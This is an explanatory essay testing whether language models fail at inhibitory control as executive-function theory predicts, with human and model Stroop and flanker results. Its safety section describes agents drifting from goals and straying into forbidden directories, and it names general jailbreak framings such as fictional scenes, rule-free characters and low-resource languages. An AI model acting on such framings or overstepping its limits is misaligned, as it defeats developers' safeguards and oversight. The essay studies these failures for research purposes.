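# Do Language Models Fail at Inhibitory Control as Executive Function Theory Predicts?

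## What are executive functions, and why look for them in language models?

Executive functions are the mental abilities that direct thought and action towards a goal, especially when habit would lead elsewhere. For example, a fluent reader who is asked to name the ink colour of the word RED printed in blue answers "blue", but more slowly than for a row of blue asterisks, because years of practice have made reading the word the stronger response. Psychologists usually attribute the delay to the effort of suppressing that response, and they explain many everyday lapses in a similar way. *Executive Functions* (Diamond, 2013) gives the example of a driver who means to run an errand on the way home but misses the turning and follows the usual route, despite being able to state the plan at any moment.

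Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, show lapses that look much the same. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) gave chatbots standing instructions such as "Always reply in French" and had each one talk to a second chatbot. Within eight rounds, the models they tested, LLaMA2-chat-70B and GPT-3.5, had drifted significantly from their instructions. The instruction was still at the top of the text from which the model produced its replies, but the model no longer followed it reliably. Both models are old by the standards of 2026, but the puzzle remains open.

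### The three functions and their tests

The study of executive functions began with brain injury. Some patients with damage to the frontal lobes, which lie behind the forehead, do well on intelligence tests but cannot manage their daily lives. This suggests that having knowledge is separate from controlling behaviour. The name came later. In *Insights from a Career at the Border of Developmental Psychology*, Diamond (2025) found no use of the term "executive function" before 1988.

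Psychologists long disagreed about whether executive function was one ability or several. Most later work builds on *The Unity and Diversity of Executive Functions* (Miyake, Friedman and colleagues, 2000), in which 137 students did nine short tasks, three for each of three proposed functions. Because a score on any single task also reflects things like language skill, the study used confirmatory factor analysis, which estimates what a group of tasks has in common and sets aside what is peculiar to each. The common parts should correlate at 1 if the three functions were a single ability, and at 0 if they were unrelated. The estimates fell between .42 and .63. A model with a single ability fitted the data significantly worse than a model with three related ones (a chi-square difference of 15.88 on 3 degrees of freedom), and a model with three unrelated abilities fitted worse still (26.74).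 The functions are therefore distinct but overlapping. *Genetic and Environmental Associations Between Processing Speed and Executive Functions*, from 2026, still uses this division, although *The unity and diversity of executive functions* (Karr, Areshenkoff and colleagues, 2018) found that later analyses of the same type supported inconsistent models.

Inhibition means holding back a habitual response, or ignoring distracting information, because the current goal requires it. A habitual, or "prepotent", response is the one that practice or training has made strongest. The ink-colour task, known as the Stroop test, is the classic measure of inhibition. Its trials are congruent when the word and ink agree and incongruent when they conflict. The interference effect is the response time on incongruent trials minus the response time on congruent trials (Keijzer, 2013, *Working Memory Capacity,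 Inhibitory Control and the Role of L2 Proficiency*). Miyake and colleagues instead used rows of asterisks as the comparison. Their students took an average of 166 milliseconds longer to name the ink colour of a conflicting word, and even the least affected student took 50 milliseconds longer.

In the flanker test, a person responds to the middle letter of a string and ignores its neighbours. If X and C call for one key and B and V for another, BBCBB is harder than XXCXX because the neighbouring letters call for the wrong key. In the simpler go/no-go test, people press a button for every stimulus except one, for which they must do nothing. Diamond regards this as an unusual case of inhibition because people don't have to replace the suppressed response with another.

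Updating concerns working memory, which is the ability to hold information ready for use while processing or changing it. In the n-back test, items appear one at a time and the person reports whether the current item matches the one *n* places earlier, so they must revise the list in memory at every step. Span tests measure how much a person can hold. Repeating digits in the order heard requires only short-term storage, while repeating them backwards also requires reordering them, which lowers the number people can recall. In *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs*, de Langis, Park and colleagues (2025) cite human averages of seven digits forwards and five backwards. More demanding span tests alternate the items with another task. In the operation span test, for instance, people alternate between checking sums and reading words, then recall all the words at the end.

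Set shifting is dropping one rule and adopting another when circumstances change. The Wisconsin Card Sorting Test measures it with cards that people can sort by colour, shape or number. They have to work out the rule from being told whether each choice was right or wrong. After a run of correct choices (eight, in the version Miyake and colleagues used), the rule changes without notice. Continuing to sort by the old rule is a perseverative error. Healthy students made 32 of these errors on average. Of the three functions, shifting best predicted the number of these errors, and adding inhibition did not significantly improve the prediction.

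Goal maintenance, which is not the same as any of the three functions, means keeping an instruction active enough to govern behaviour. It draws on working memory, and it also supports inhibition because, as Diamond argues, people must keep a goal in mind to know which responses to hold back. Goal maintenance can fail even when people remember the instruction. Three-year-olds who have been sorting cards by colour often continue to do so after an experimenter tells them to sort by shape, even though they can state the new rule correctly when asked.

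### How a language model uses an instruction

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The model computes a probability for every possible next token based on all the text so far. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Training on an enormous amount of text sets these probabilities and makes some continuations very likely, and these are the closest thing a model has to habitual responses. For example, after "once upon a", almost all the probability falls on "time".

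Developers then train the model further. Instruction training uses examples of requests paired with suitable responses, so that the model carries out a request when it might otherwise have continued the text with whatever was most likely to come next. Safety training teaches the model to decline requests that its developers do not want it to fulfil. Both kinds of training teach the model to override continuations that the original text made likely, but the model has no separate component for overriding. Further training adjusts the same parameters (the numbers inside the network) that carry the habits learned from the original text. The result is a single set of probabilities in which refusing a dangerous request is usually more likely than answering it.

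Everything the model can consult during a conversation is in its context window, including the system prompt (the developer's standing instruction, placed at the start), the user's messages and the model's own earlier replies. None of this text fades as long as it fits in the window. A person who has been talking for three hours may have only a vague memory of how the conversation began, whereas a model computes its hundredth reply from the exact wording of the first instruction. When a chatbot stops following an instruction to reply in French, the explanation therefore has to lie in how strongly the instruction affects its replies, rather than in ordinary forgetting.

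In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, attention weights settle this. The network represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers, and from it computes three more vectors: a query, a key and a value. To process the current token, the network compares that token's query with the keys of all the tokens so far, itself included. Better matches get higher scores. A function called softmax then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the result is a weighted average of the values:

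output = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₜvₜ

Here each v is one token's value vector and each a is that token's weight. A model repeats this calculation in parallel units called heads and in successive layers, each with its own learned settings.

Since the attention weights add up to 1, any weight given to new text leaves less for the old. If a head spread its weight evenly, a 100-token system prompt would receive a tenth of the total after 900 more tokens, and a hundredth after 9,900. Real heads learn to give some tokens more weight than others, and a small weight on a decisive word can still change the output. But the arithmetic shows how an instruction can be fully available to a model and have little influence on what it writes.

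The word "attention" is misleading here because attention in a transformer has little in common with attention in people. *Attention in Psychology, Neuroscience, and Machine Learning* (Lindsay, 2020) defines human attention as the ability to "flexibly control limited computational resources". *From generative AI to the brain* summarises the usual view in neuroscience, that deliberate attention works through signals from higher brain regions that adjust processing in sensory ones. A transformer has no such higher region. It computes its attention weights from the same token vectors that it then averages, so a low weight on an instruction is not a lapse of concentration. *Through the Looking Glass*, which compares attention weights with readers' eye movements, finds the analogy useful as a method but "cognitively hazardous if taken literally".

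### Why researchers borrowed the tests

Given these differences, the reason for trying psychologists' tests on models is mostly practical. Psychologists cannot observe mental processes directly, so they designed tasks to infer them, and de Langis and colleagues point out that the inner workings of a language model pose a similar problem. They add that one result on one task is weak evidence, since it may be an artefact of the materials, and that only agreement among quite different tasks should persuade anyone.

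An early study, Vazquez's *Artificial Neuropsychology* (2023), used the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs, to examine whether language models were developing executive functions. In *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (2026), De Langis, Park and colleagues reported working memory scores above human norms in most cases, but also signs of weak attentional control and flexibility. Other papers describe models in similar terms. *Automatic Minds* (2025) likens them to people under hypnosis, fluent at completing patterns but with unreliable executive oversight. *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (2026) classes a model's failure to refuse a harmful request as a disorder of behavioural control. *Position* (2026) presents errors by ChatGPT-5, on a Sudoku puzzle and elsewhere, as examples of missing executive function, but a few chosen failures cannot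 establish how common a weakness is or what causes it.

The comparison between people and models may also be misleading. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) counts the three executive functions among the skills essential to human reasoning. But it also reports the objection that people develop such skills by pursuing goals in a physical and social world, while models learn passively from text. A model might therefore fail the same test as a person for an unrelated reason.

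### Jailbreaks, instruction drift and goal drift

The question matters for safety because several known failures of language models resemble failures of self-control. For example, a jailbreak is an input that gets a model to fulfil a request its developers trained it to refuse. The user might present the request as a scene in a novel or ask the model to play a character who has no rules. The model would normally refuse the same request if the user made it directly.

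In instruction drift, a model follows an earlier instruction less closely as a conversation grows longer. The chatbot that abandons French is an example. In the same experiments, Li and colleagues found that over successive rounds the chatbot also began to adopt the instruction they had given to its conversation partner. They warn that a chatbot that drifts from the safety rules in its system prompt becomes easier to jailbreak.

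Goal drift affects agents, which are language models that act over many steps by calling tools and reading the results. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, define it as an agent's tendency to deviate from its original objective over time. Their example is a coding agent that is allowed to change only certain files, and that might respect this limit at first but later stray into forbidden directories. In their experiments, the agent managed a simulated investment fund. In some runs, its goal was to minimise carbon emissions, and it then received news reports, and emails from stakeholders who wanted higher profits. None of these told it to change its goal. In other runs, the agent had to pursue one goal temporarily and then return to the other. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, found that most newer models keep their goal despite the emails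 and news, but that many drift when they take over from a weaker agent that has already drifted.

The hypothesis is that these three failures correspond to weak inhibition, weak goal maintenance and weak set shifting. On this account, a jailbreak succeeds because the pull towards answering overcomes the trained refusal, much as reading a colour word interferes with naming the colour of its ink. Instruction drift resembles the behaviour of the three-year-olds, in that the rule is still present but no longer governs behaviour. Goal drift corresponds to perseveration on the card-sorting test, because the agent keeps pursuing an interim goal after it should have dropped it. If the correspondence holds, short, cheap tests might warn developers of failures they would otherwise discover only in long or hostile use.

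The match between goal drift and set shifting is the weakest of these. It fits an agent that has spent many steps seeking profit and cannot return to cutting emissions. But an agent that gives up on cutting emissions because of a few emails has changed its goal too easily, and weak goal maintenance would be a better description.

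## What exactly does the theory predict?

People can easily blame almost any mistake on weak executive function after the fact, so testing the idea requires stating in advance which mistakes should occur, under which conditions, and which results would count against it. Most of the necessary detail comes from two sources in psychology, a small neural network that performs the Stroop test and a series of experiments on people who ignore instructions they remember.

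### Two pathways in competition

Psychologists used to explain the Stroop effect by classing reading as an automatic process, which is fast and needs no attention, and colour naming as a controlled one, which is slow and needs attention. Cohen, Dunbar and McClelland (1990), in *On the Control of Automatic Processes*, argued that the two processes might differ only in strength, and built an artificial neural network to show that this difference was enough to produce the effect.

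The network has one pathway for ink colours and another for words. Both lead through a layer of intermediate units to the same two responses, "red" and "green". Activation builds up over repeated cycles until one response passes a threshold, and the number of cycles represents reaction time. Two other units encode the task instruction, one for naming colours and one for reading words.

Cohen and colleagues trained the network on words about ten times as often as on colours, to mimic people's greater practice at reading, and this made the connections in the word pathway stronger. They never trained it on a word and a colour together, since people rarely meet such stimuli. The network therefore had no practice at resolving conflict between the two when they tested it.

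The instruction makes one pathway more responsive. Each intermediate unit has a negative bias, which keeps it almost inactive. Switching on the colour-naming unit cancels this bias in the colour pathway but not in the word pathway, so words have less effect, though still some. If the word RED appears during colour naming, its intermediate unit receives 2.63 from the word and −4 from the bias, a total of −1.37. The logistic function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which converts any number into one between 0 and 1, turns this into an activation of 0.2. During word reading, the intermediate unit for an ignored colour reaches only 0.14, and its connections to the responses are weaker too.

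This leakage is enough to reproduce the human pattern, in which a conflicting word slows colour naming, a matching word speeds it up by a smaller amount, and ink colour barely affects reading. In a 1982 experiment by Glaser and Glaser, a colour did not slow reading even when it appeared 400 milliseconds before the word. This counts against an older explanation that words interfere because people process them faster. In the network, too, colour had only a slight effect on reading when it was given a head start.

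Whether a response counts as habitual depends on which response it competes with. MacLeod and Dunbar (1988) taught people to use colour words as names for arbitrary shapes. After one day of practice, ink colour interfered with naming the shapes, while the shapes had no effect on naming the ink. Colour naming, the weaker response in the ordinary Stroop test, was therefore the stronger one at first. After 20 days and 2,520 trials with each shape, the shapes interfered strongly with naming the ink, and the ink had much less effect on naming the shapes. The network showed the same reversal after the same amount of practice. Researchers who test a language model therefore have to check which response is stronger in that model, since it may differ from the stronger response in people.

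The amount of control a task needs also depends on the strength of the competing response. When Cohen and colleagues gradually reduced the activation of the instruction unit, both tasks slowed down. Colour naming needed more support from the instruction when it competed with a word than when it competed with a newly learned shape. By the same logic, a language model might suppress a weak competing response but fail to suppress a strong one, even if its capacity for control stays the same.

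The network leaves out much of what people usually mean by executive function. It has no mechanism for understanding an instruction or deciding how much attention to give it, because Cohen and colleagues assumed another system had already done this. It also produces too little interference between equally practised tasks, and it does not explain why a word interferes less when it appears well before the colour.

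The network also has no separate mechanism for suppressing words. LibreTexts' *Top down Cognitive Control from Sustained PFC Firing* describes control in this model as support for the weaker response, although Cohen and colleagues suspected that the brain uses both support and suppression. If control works mainly through support, inhibition depends largely on keeping the goal active. The hypothesis attributes jailbreaks to weak inhibition and instruction drift to weak goal maintenance, but these may then be the same weakness.

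Interference can also arise without weak control. Prabhakaran, Grasemann and colleagues (2025), in *How the Stroop Effect Arises from Optimal Response Times*, built a different network that named 16 colours. Its accuracy was 100% with matching words, 87.5% with no word and 83% with conflicting words. Giving words more influence made naming faster but caused more errors when the word conflicted with the colour, so the researchers chose a setting that balanced speed against errors. On their account, interference is a side effect of responding efficiently. Some interference in a language model may likewise be a side effect of a habit that is useful most of the time.

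### A worked example

A simplified calculation shows what weak control should look like in test scores. The numbers here are invented for illustration and do not come from the 1990 network. Suppose the word pathway has a strength of 3 and the colour pathway a strength of 2. The instruction sets a "gate" on each pathway, a number between 0 and 1 that determines how much of its evidence gets through. The task is to name the colour, so:

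evidence for the correct answer = (colour gate × 2) ± (word gate × 3)

The sign is plus if the word matches the colour and minus if it conflicts. The logistic function then converts the evidence into the probability of a correct answer.

With firm control, the colour gate is 0.9 and the word gate is 0.3. The evidence on an incongruent trial is then 1.8 − 0.9 = 0.9, which gives an accuracy of about 0.71. With weak control, the colour gate is 0.7 and the word gate is 0.5, so the evidence is 1.4 − 1.5 = −0.1. Accuracy falls to about 0.48, which means responses follow the word slightly more often than the colour. The table also includes trials with no word, and a case with firm control but colours that are hard to see.

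| Case | Conflicting word | No word | Matching word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm control | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| Weak control | 0.48 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Firm control, colour strength reduced from 2 to 1 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.86 |

Of the two standard types of trial, weak control lowers accuracy only on incongruent ones. It slightly raises accuracy on congruent trials, because the helpful word has more influence on the response.

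Poor perception lowers accuracy on incongruent trials by almost as much. It also increases the interference effect, from 0.23 to 0.36, so a large interference effect does not prove that control is weak. The other two columns help distinguish the explanations because poor perception lowers accuracy there too, most clearly when there is no word. A good test of a language model therefore needs trials without distraction.

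The example uses accuracy because interference shows up differently in people and language models. In the Stroop test, people mostly slow down and still give the right answer. A standard language model does roughly the same amount of computation for each token, so it has no close equivalent of a slow response. Researchers have to look instead at its errors or the probabilities it assigns to each answer.

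### Rare conflict and forgotten goals

The human results most comparable to a language model's errors come from Stroop tests in which conflict is rare. Kane and Engle (2003), in *Working-Memory Capacity and the Control of Attention*, compared people with high and low scores on a span test in five experiments. When most trials were congruent, people with low scores made more errors on the rare incongruent trials. When few or no trials were congruent, the groups differed in how much conflict slowed them but not in accuracy.

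Kane and Engle attributed this to goal maintenance. If most words match their colours, a person who lapses into reading still gets most answers right, and nothing in the task brings the goal back to mind. Frequent conflict keeps reminding people of the goal, and this effect can last. When people did a mostly congruent block after one with frequent conflict, working-memory capacity again predicted their speed but not their errors. *Goal neglect links Stroop interference with working memory capacity* (2012) likewise reports a significant correlation between capacity and interference only in a printed version of the test with many congruent trials.

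*Semantic Stroop interference is modulated by the availability of executive resources* (Sulpizio, Spinelli and Scaltritti, 2024) describes two kinds of control that fit these results. Proactive control means keeping attention on the goal before any conflict appears, which takes sustained effort. Reactive control means refocusing only once a conflict has appeared, and people who rely on it tend to show more interference. A chatbot that begins a harmful answer and then breaks off to refuse would resemble a person using reactive control.

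Rare conflict also affects people in ways that don't depend on their goals. Bugg and Crump (2012), in *In Support of a Distinction between Voluntary and Stimulus-Driven Control*, reviewed experiments that varied how often conflict occurred, and found that interference is reliably larger when most trials are congruent. In one experiment, by Jacoby and colleagues, some words usually matched their colour and others usually conflicted, mixed together at random. People could not know which kind was coming, but they still showed less interference from the words that usually conflicted. They may have learned to filter out those particular words, or learned which response tended to go with each word. A language model could learn similar patterns from the examples in its context window, so a fair test has to vary how often conflict occurs without making particular words predict particular answers.

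The effect of a second task is less certain. Sulpizio and colleagues cite studies in which holding information in memory made people easier to distract. They also cite a study by Kalanthroff and colleagues that combined the Stroop test with an n-back test. Remembering letters from two trials earlier slowed congruent and incongruent responses by similar amounts, so the Stroop effect did not grow.

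### Knowing a rule and not following it

Goal neglect means failing to act on a requirement that one can still state correctly. The psychologist John Duncan and colleagues described it in 1996. In their task, people read out letters from one side of a screen, and a plus or minus sign told them which side to read next. Some people ignored the sign, yet could explain afterwards what it meant. People with low scores on tests of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, were especially likely to do this.

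*Goal neglect and knowledge chunking in the construction of novel behaviour* (Bhandari and Duncan, 2014) describes a later experiment, from 2008, which showed that the instructions themselves can cause neglect. People saw pairs of digits surrounded by coloured shapes. If the two shapes matched in either colour or form, but not both, they had to press a key on the side of the larger digit. Otherwise, they had to do nothing. One group received only these rules. The other group also learned and practised adding the digits whenever no shapes appeared, but the experimenters then told them that the main part would include no such trials.

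Both groups therefore performed the same task, but the group with the fuller instructions was much more likely to neglect a rule, for instance by pressing a key when the shapes matched in both respects. Many who neglected a rule could still state it afterwards. Duncan and colleagues proposed that people assemble instructions into a "task model", a mental representation of everything the task requires, and that its parts compete for limited space.

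Bhandari and Duncan then gave people tasks made up of two separate sub-tasks and added rules to one or the other. Extra rules led people to neglect other rules in the same sub-task but not rules in the other one, so neglect did not depend simply on the total number of rules. It developed over the first few trials, as people began turning the instructions into behaviour. The comparable prediction for a chatbot with a long system prompt is that ten closely related rules about refunds should make it neglect refund rules more than ten rules about an unrelated subject would.

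Neglect can also appear late in a task. *Characterising goal neglect by investigating the effects of complexity and task structure* (Biondo, 2017) examined when people made errors. Early neglect was consistent with a badly assembled task model, while later neglect looked more like a failure to keep watching for when a rule applied. People made more errors, and more of them late in the task, when long practice was combined with rare critical events. An agent that works for hours under a restriction that seldom matters faces similar conditions.

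### Six predictions

Applied to language models, this research gives six predictions.

1. Errors should concentrate on trials where the habitual response conflicts with the goal. A model with weak control should do well when the two agree and nearly as well when there is no distraction. An agent should likewise break a restriction mainly when the restriction stands in the way of what it would otherwise do. A similar drop in accuracy on every kind of trial would count against the theory.

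2. The errors should be the habitual response. Shown the word RED in blue ink, a model that fails should answer "red" and not "green". In a test with four colours, a model that guessed at random among the three wrong answers would pick the written word only a third of the time, so a much higher share would point to interference.

3. Errors should rise with load or when conflict is rare, and reminders should help. The human evidence is stronger for rare conflict and for complicated instructions than for a second task. Repeating an instruction just before it applies should reduce errors, even though the original wording is still in the context window.

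4. After a rule change, errors should follow the old rule. A model that has been sorting by colour should continue to sort by colour, and should do so more often after a longer run of correct answers. In the 1990 network, practice strengthened a habit by changing the connections. A language model's parameters do not change during a conversation, so any habit it forms there has to come from the influence of the earlier text.

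5. A model that breaks a rule should still be able to state it. This is the mark of goal neglect in people, but it is easier for a language model, which can copy the rule from its context window. A more demanding check is to ask whether a particular reply would break the rule. A model that answers correctly and then gives that reply anyway shows a clearer gap between knowledge and behaviour.

6. Scores on different tests of the same function should correlate, and they should forecast lapses in ordinary use. Models that do badly on the Stroop test should also do badly on the flanker test and give in to more jailbreaks than other models of similar general ability. This is the most demanding prediction, since even in people inhibition tests correlate only weakly and their value for forecasting behaviour is disputed.

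### Rival explanations

Several other explanations predict some of the same errors, so a model's behavior could match one or two of these predictions without the model having weak executive function.

A model may have misunderstood the task. If it takes "name the colour" to mean "name the colour that the word refers to", it will give the written word every time, so it will get every incongruent trial wrong and every congruent trial right. That fits the first two predictions better than a real failure of control would. But errors caused by a misunderstanding should not depend on how rare incongruent trials are, and a clearer instruction or a worked example should remove them. Errors from the start are weaker evidence of misunderstanding, since people's goal neglect also sets in within a few trials.

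Poor perception is a particular risk in tests designed for human eyes. A language model may receive the flanker string BBCBB as one or two tokens and have trouble identifying the middle letter. If so, it should also struggle with the easier string XXCXX. As the worked example showed, comparing incongruent trials with congruent ones may not be enough to detect this problem, so researchers also need to know how well the model identifies the target alone.

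Gaps in training could explain failures in unusual situations. Suppose a model refuses a dangerous request in English but answers it in a language that its safety training hardly covered. It may never have learned to refuse in that language, in which case the habit of answering had no refusal to overcome. The 1990 network, by contrast, could name colours despite conflicting words it had never met in training, because the instruction acted on the whole pathway. Missing training is the better explanation if a model's failures cluster in unfamiliar formats, even when the competing response is weak, but weak control becomes more plausible if the model fails in familiar formats when the competing response is strong.

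A model may also have learned a ranking of instructions. Developers can train models to give a system prompt priority over a user's message, but a model may learn a different order than intended. A chatbot that stops replying in French after a user writes in English may be giving priority to the user's latest message. Researchers can test this by moving the same instruction between the system prompt and the user's message while keeping the competing response the same. If the model follows a ranking, obedience should depend on where the instruction appears, whereas the executive function account predicts that, with the position fixed, obedience will fall as the competing response gets stronger.

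Finally, a model may fail to recognise a request as harmful. A jailbreak that presents instructions for a weapon as dialogue in a novel may work because the model treats it as an ordinary writing task. The trained refusal then never competes with the tendency to comply, much as a person who doesn't notice a stop signal has no reason to stop. Researchers can ask the model separately whether the request is harmful. If the answer is no, poor recognition is the simpler explanation. If the answer is yes and the model still complies with the same request, the case for a failure of inhibition is stronger, although the model could also comply because it has learned to rank helpfulness above refusal.

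## Are models worse than people at ignoring a distracting response?

Most of the language models tested on conflict tasks do worse than people, and when they fail, they usually give the distracting response. But the gap is small for some larger models, and in one flanker experiment, models that wrote out their reasoning before answering came close to human accuracy or exceeded it.

### Naming colours in a long list

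The closest copy of the original Stroop test comes from Patel, Wang and Fan (2025), in *Supplementary Materials*, an early account of an experiment that the journal PNAS Nexus published in full in June 2026. They showed GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two leading models of the time, images of up to 40 words and asked them to either read the words or name the print colours. Dolan (2026), in *Advanced AI models suffer a near-total collapse on classic psychology test*, describes five kinds of list: words that all matched their colours, words that all conflicted with their colours, a mix of the two, neutral office words, and strings of the letter X.

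GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both did well with short lists. GPT-4o named 91% of the colours correctly when a list had five conflicting words, according to the PNAS Nexus press release *AI fails classic attention test*, but only 57% with ten words and 15% with 40. TechRadar's *AIs like ChatGPT fall apart in classic 'Stroop' psychological test* reports that Claude scored 76% at 20 words, compared with 22% for GPT-4o, but only 24% at 40. People stay at around 95% even in tests that last up to an hour.

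List length alone cannot explain these failures. Both models could still read the words almost perfectly, and the paper's abstract, which Neuroscience News' *Stroop Test Exposes Inherent LLM Flaw* reprints, describes accuracy on matching lists as excellent throughout. With strings of X, the models named virtually every colour correctly. They could therefore see the colours, keep their place in the list and follow an instruction to name colours, as long as the words did not name different ones. The first prediction requires this pattern, and the strings of X provide the distraction-free trials that a good test needs.

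The models did even worse on mixed lists, getting almost none of the conflicting words right. Press accounts have confused these results with the others. Dolan reports that GPT-4o's accuracy on "incongruent trials" was 1% at both 20 and 40 words and that Claude's was 10% at 40 words, which contradicts the figures above. Those numbers almost certainly describe the conflicting words in mixed lists, since PNAS Nexus reports accuracy near zero there and heise's *Stroop effect* reports 0% at 40 words.

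Models that score near zero must also have been giving wrong answers systematically, because a model that had lost track of the colours and guessed would sometimes be right by luck. Dolan reports that the models went back to reading the words, which matches the second prediction. The January 2025 abstract described a fall "toward chance levels", which would have suggested guessing, but the published version describes "near-total performance collapse".

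The mixed lists also resemble the human experiments in which conflict was rare, because reading the words by mistake still gives some right answers. A language model may have an additional problem because its earlier answers stay in its context window. If several of them happen to match the printed words, the text so far looks like a transcript of the list, and the most likely continuation is the next printed word. Comparing lists with the same items in a different order could help test this explanation.

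In September 2025, the researchers ran a smaller test of GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. TechRadar quotes them as finding that these models offered only "slight" improvements and had "ongoing executive attention deficiencies". Newer models have since replaced all five, so the results are best read as describing systems from 2024 and 2025.

### Is the transformer to blame?

Patel and colleagues think the problem lies in the design of transformers, which have no explicit mechanism for giving a goal priority over competing information. Patel told Dolan that transformer attention can place only a "soft constraint" on reading, while an executive control mechanism would impose a hard one. Softmax does give every token a nonzero weight, so a printed word always has some influence.

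Soft constraints can be enough, however. In the 1990 network of Cohen and colleagues, the instruction to name colours also left the word pathway partly active, but the network still produced the correct response. Whether a soft constraint is enough depends on how much influence the distracting response still has. Patel accepts that models could probably handle longer lists reliably with more training data, but regards this as control learned for one task, not a general ability. That may be right, but an experiment on a few transformers cannot show that the transformer design is responsible. Showing that would require a comparison with models of a different design and similar training.

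Some of the trouble may also begin before the language model processes the image. Many vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, first use a separate network called an image encoder to turn a picture into vectors. *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision Language Models* (2026) tested CLIP, a network that matches images with captions and that developers often use as an encoder. The test used 23,338 images of colour words, all but ten of them incongruent, with varied backgrounds, brightness and saturation. CLIP identified the word 99.5% of the time but the ink colour only 15.9% of the time, compared with the 10% expected from random guessing among ten colours.

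CLIP only scores how well captions fit an image, so its bias towards words cannot come from failing to maintain a goal. If a vision-language model receives vectors that represent the word clearly but the colour poorly, maintaining the instruction will not restore the missing colour information. GPT-4o scored 91% on five-word lists, so it had usable colour information there. But in a crowded image the words might displace some of that information, and testing with strings of X would not detect this because they have no competing meaning.

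According to the press release, when Claude 3.5 Sonnet received an image of ten conflicting words and no instructions, it recognised the Stroop test and listed each word with its colour, but got only seven of the ten colours right. Recognising the test was evidently not enough for the model to name every colour correctly, but a single conversation without a stated goal is weak evidence about goal maintenance.

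### The Stroop test in text

A text version of the test doesn't depend on a model's vision. *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gave text versions of 13 psychological tests to 54 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and compared the results with published human data. The models came from 23 families and had between 0.36 billion and 141 billion parameters. Three wrote out their reasoning first, and the other 51 answered directly. In the Stroop test, a written label replaced the ink colour, and the model had to name the colour on the label and ignore the word. The trials followed the order of three sequences that human participants had completed.

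Models got 92.6% of congruent trials and 55.5% of incongruent trials right, while people got 97.6% and 92.5%. The interference effect was therefore 37.1 percentage points in models and 5.1 in people, a difference of 32.0 points (95% interval: 24.7 to 44.8).

The errors fit the second prediction well. Models gave the distracting word on 37.6% of incongruent trials, compared with 4.2% for people. The gap appears in all 23 families and remains at least 31.8 points when any one family is left out, but it is only 8.9 points for the nine models with at least 27 billion parameters. Models were wrong on 44.5% of incongruent trials, so the distracting word accounts for about 84% of their errors. Even if the test had only three colours, guessing between the two wrong ones would produce that word only half the time. The word accounts for about 56% of people's errors (4.2% of trials out of 7.5%), so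 the models' errors fit the prediction more closely than people's do.

Misunderstanding the task could also produce these results. A model that misinterpreted the instructions and repeated the word would get every congruent trial right and every incongruent trial wrong, and an average of 55.5% could come from a mix of models that always succeed and models that always fail. Hou and colleagues separately analyzed the 51 models that scored above chance on congruent trials and found an excess of 34.8 points. But they point out that a model can pass that check by reading the word. Every trial in the text Stroop includes a distracting word, so the test offers no better check of whether a model understood the task.

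It is also unclear why the word should be the habitual response in this version. People who take the original test have had far more practice at reading words than at naming colours. Here, the word and the label are both text, and a model has no obvious reason to be better at repeating one than the other. The interference may come from the layout of the prompt or from the word's prominence in it. Asking models to name the word and ignore the label would help to settle this. If the word is the stronger response, the label should interfere much less than the word does.

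The habitual response is more obvious in an older set of text problems from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest launched in 2022 to find tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. In one winning task, a model had to end a famous saying with an unexpected word, such as completing "Absence makes the heart grow" with "heavy". The memorised ending, "fonder", competes with the instruction. Larger models did worse on this task, presumably because they had learned the sayings better. A larger model may have stronger habits to overcome as well as a better grasp of instructions, and the balance between the two can vary by task.

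### Flankers and withheld responses

In the flanker test, the distraction comes from neighbouring letters. De Langis and colleagues tested six models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2 families, with 7 to 72 billion parameters. They used thirty versions of the prompts because small changes of wording can alter a model's answers. In one example, the model must answer "yes" if the middle letter is C and "no" if it is B. On incongruent strings, the models were right 40–60% of the time, compared with 93–96% for people. When the models answered correctly, they assigned that answer a lower probability on incongruent strings than on congruent ones.

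The researchers checked that no two letters shared a token, which removes one possible cause of poor perception, but a model could still perceive every letter and fail to identify the middle one. On a congruent string this makes no difference, because all the letters call for the same response. On BBCBB, a model that picked a letter at random would choose B four times out of five and appear to be following the flankers. The two predictions therefore cannot separate weak inhibition from trouble with counting positions. There is some evidence of the latter, since one model's written reasoning raised the possibility that the "middle" letter was the third in the sequence and not the exact centre.

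Hou and colleagues' flanker test asked whether the central arrow pointed left or right. Only 18 of the 54 models scored above chance on congruent trials, where all the arrows point the same way. Among those 18, the interference effect exceeded the human value by 31.9 points, with a 95% interval from 17.6 to 46.7. Across all 54 models, the effect was 12.5 points against 5.9 in people, a difference that could be due to chance. Most models did the basic task so poorly that conflict could hardly lower their scores, so a small interference effect can mean either that a model ignores distractions well or that it cannot do the task.

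The same study included a go/no-go test. Models had to answer PRESS for one colour word and WITHHOLD for anything else, with the recent trials still visible. The table compares the three tests and separately shows the nine models with at least 27 billion parameters. None of these nine wrote out its reasoning.

| Measure in CogBattery | People | All 54 models | Nine largest models |
|---|---|---|---|
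| Stroop: extra errors when word and label conflict | 5.1 points | 37.1 points | about 9 points |
| Flanker: extra errors when the arrows conflict | 5.9 points | 12.5 points | about 16 points |
| Go/no-go: responses that should have been withheld | 21.4% | 25.4% | 0% |

The larger models' perfect record on the go/no-go test is less impressive than it looks. People fail this test mainly because they are pressing a key quickly and repeatedly, and their finger moves before they can stop it. The text version has no deadline and requires no movement. A model reads a colour word and chooses between two answers, much as it would in any other classification task. A long run of PRESS answers in the context window could still make another PRESS more likely, and the larger models still made no errors, but this tendency is much weaker than the habit the human test creates.

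The lack of time pressure also complicates the other comparisons. People taking a Stroop or flanker test can avoid many errors by slowing down on difficult trials, but a model that answers directly cannot. Hou and colleagues did not test people on the text versions, so some of the difference between human and model scores may come from the change in format.

### Do larger models ignore distractions better?

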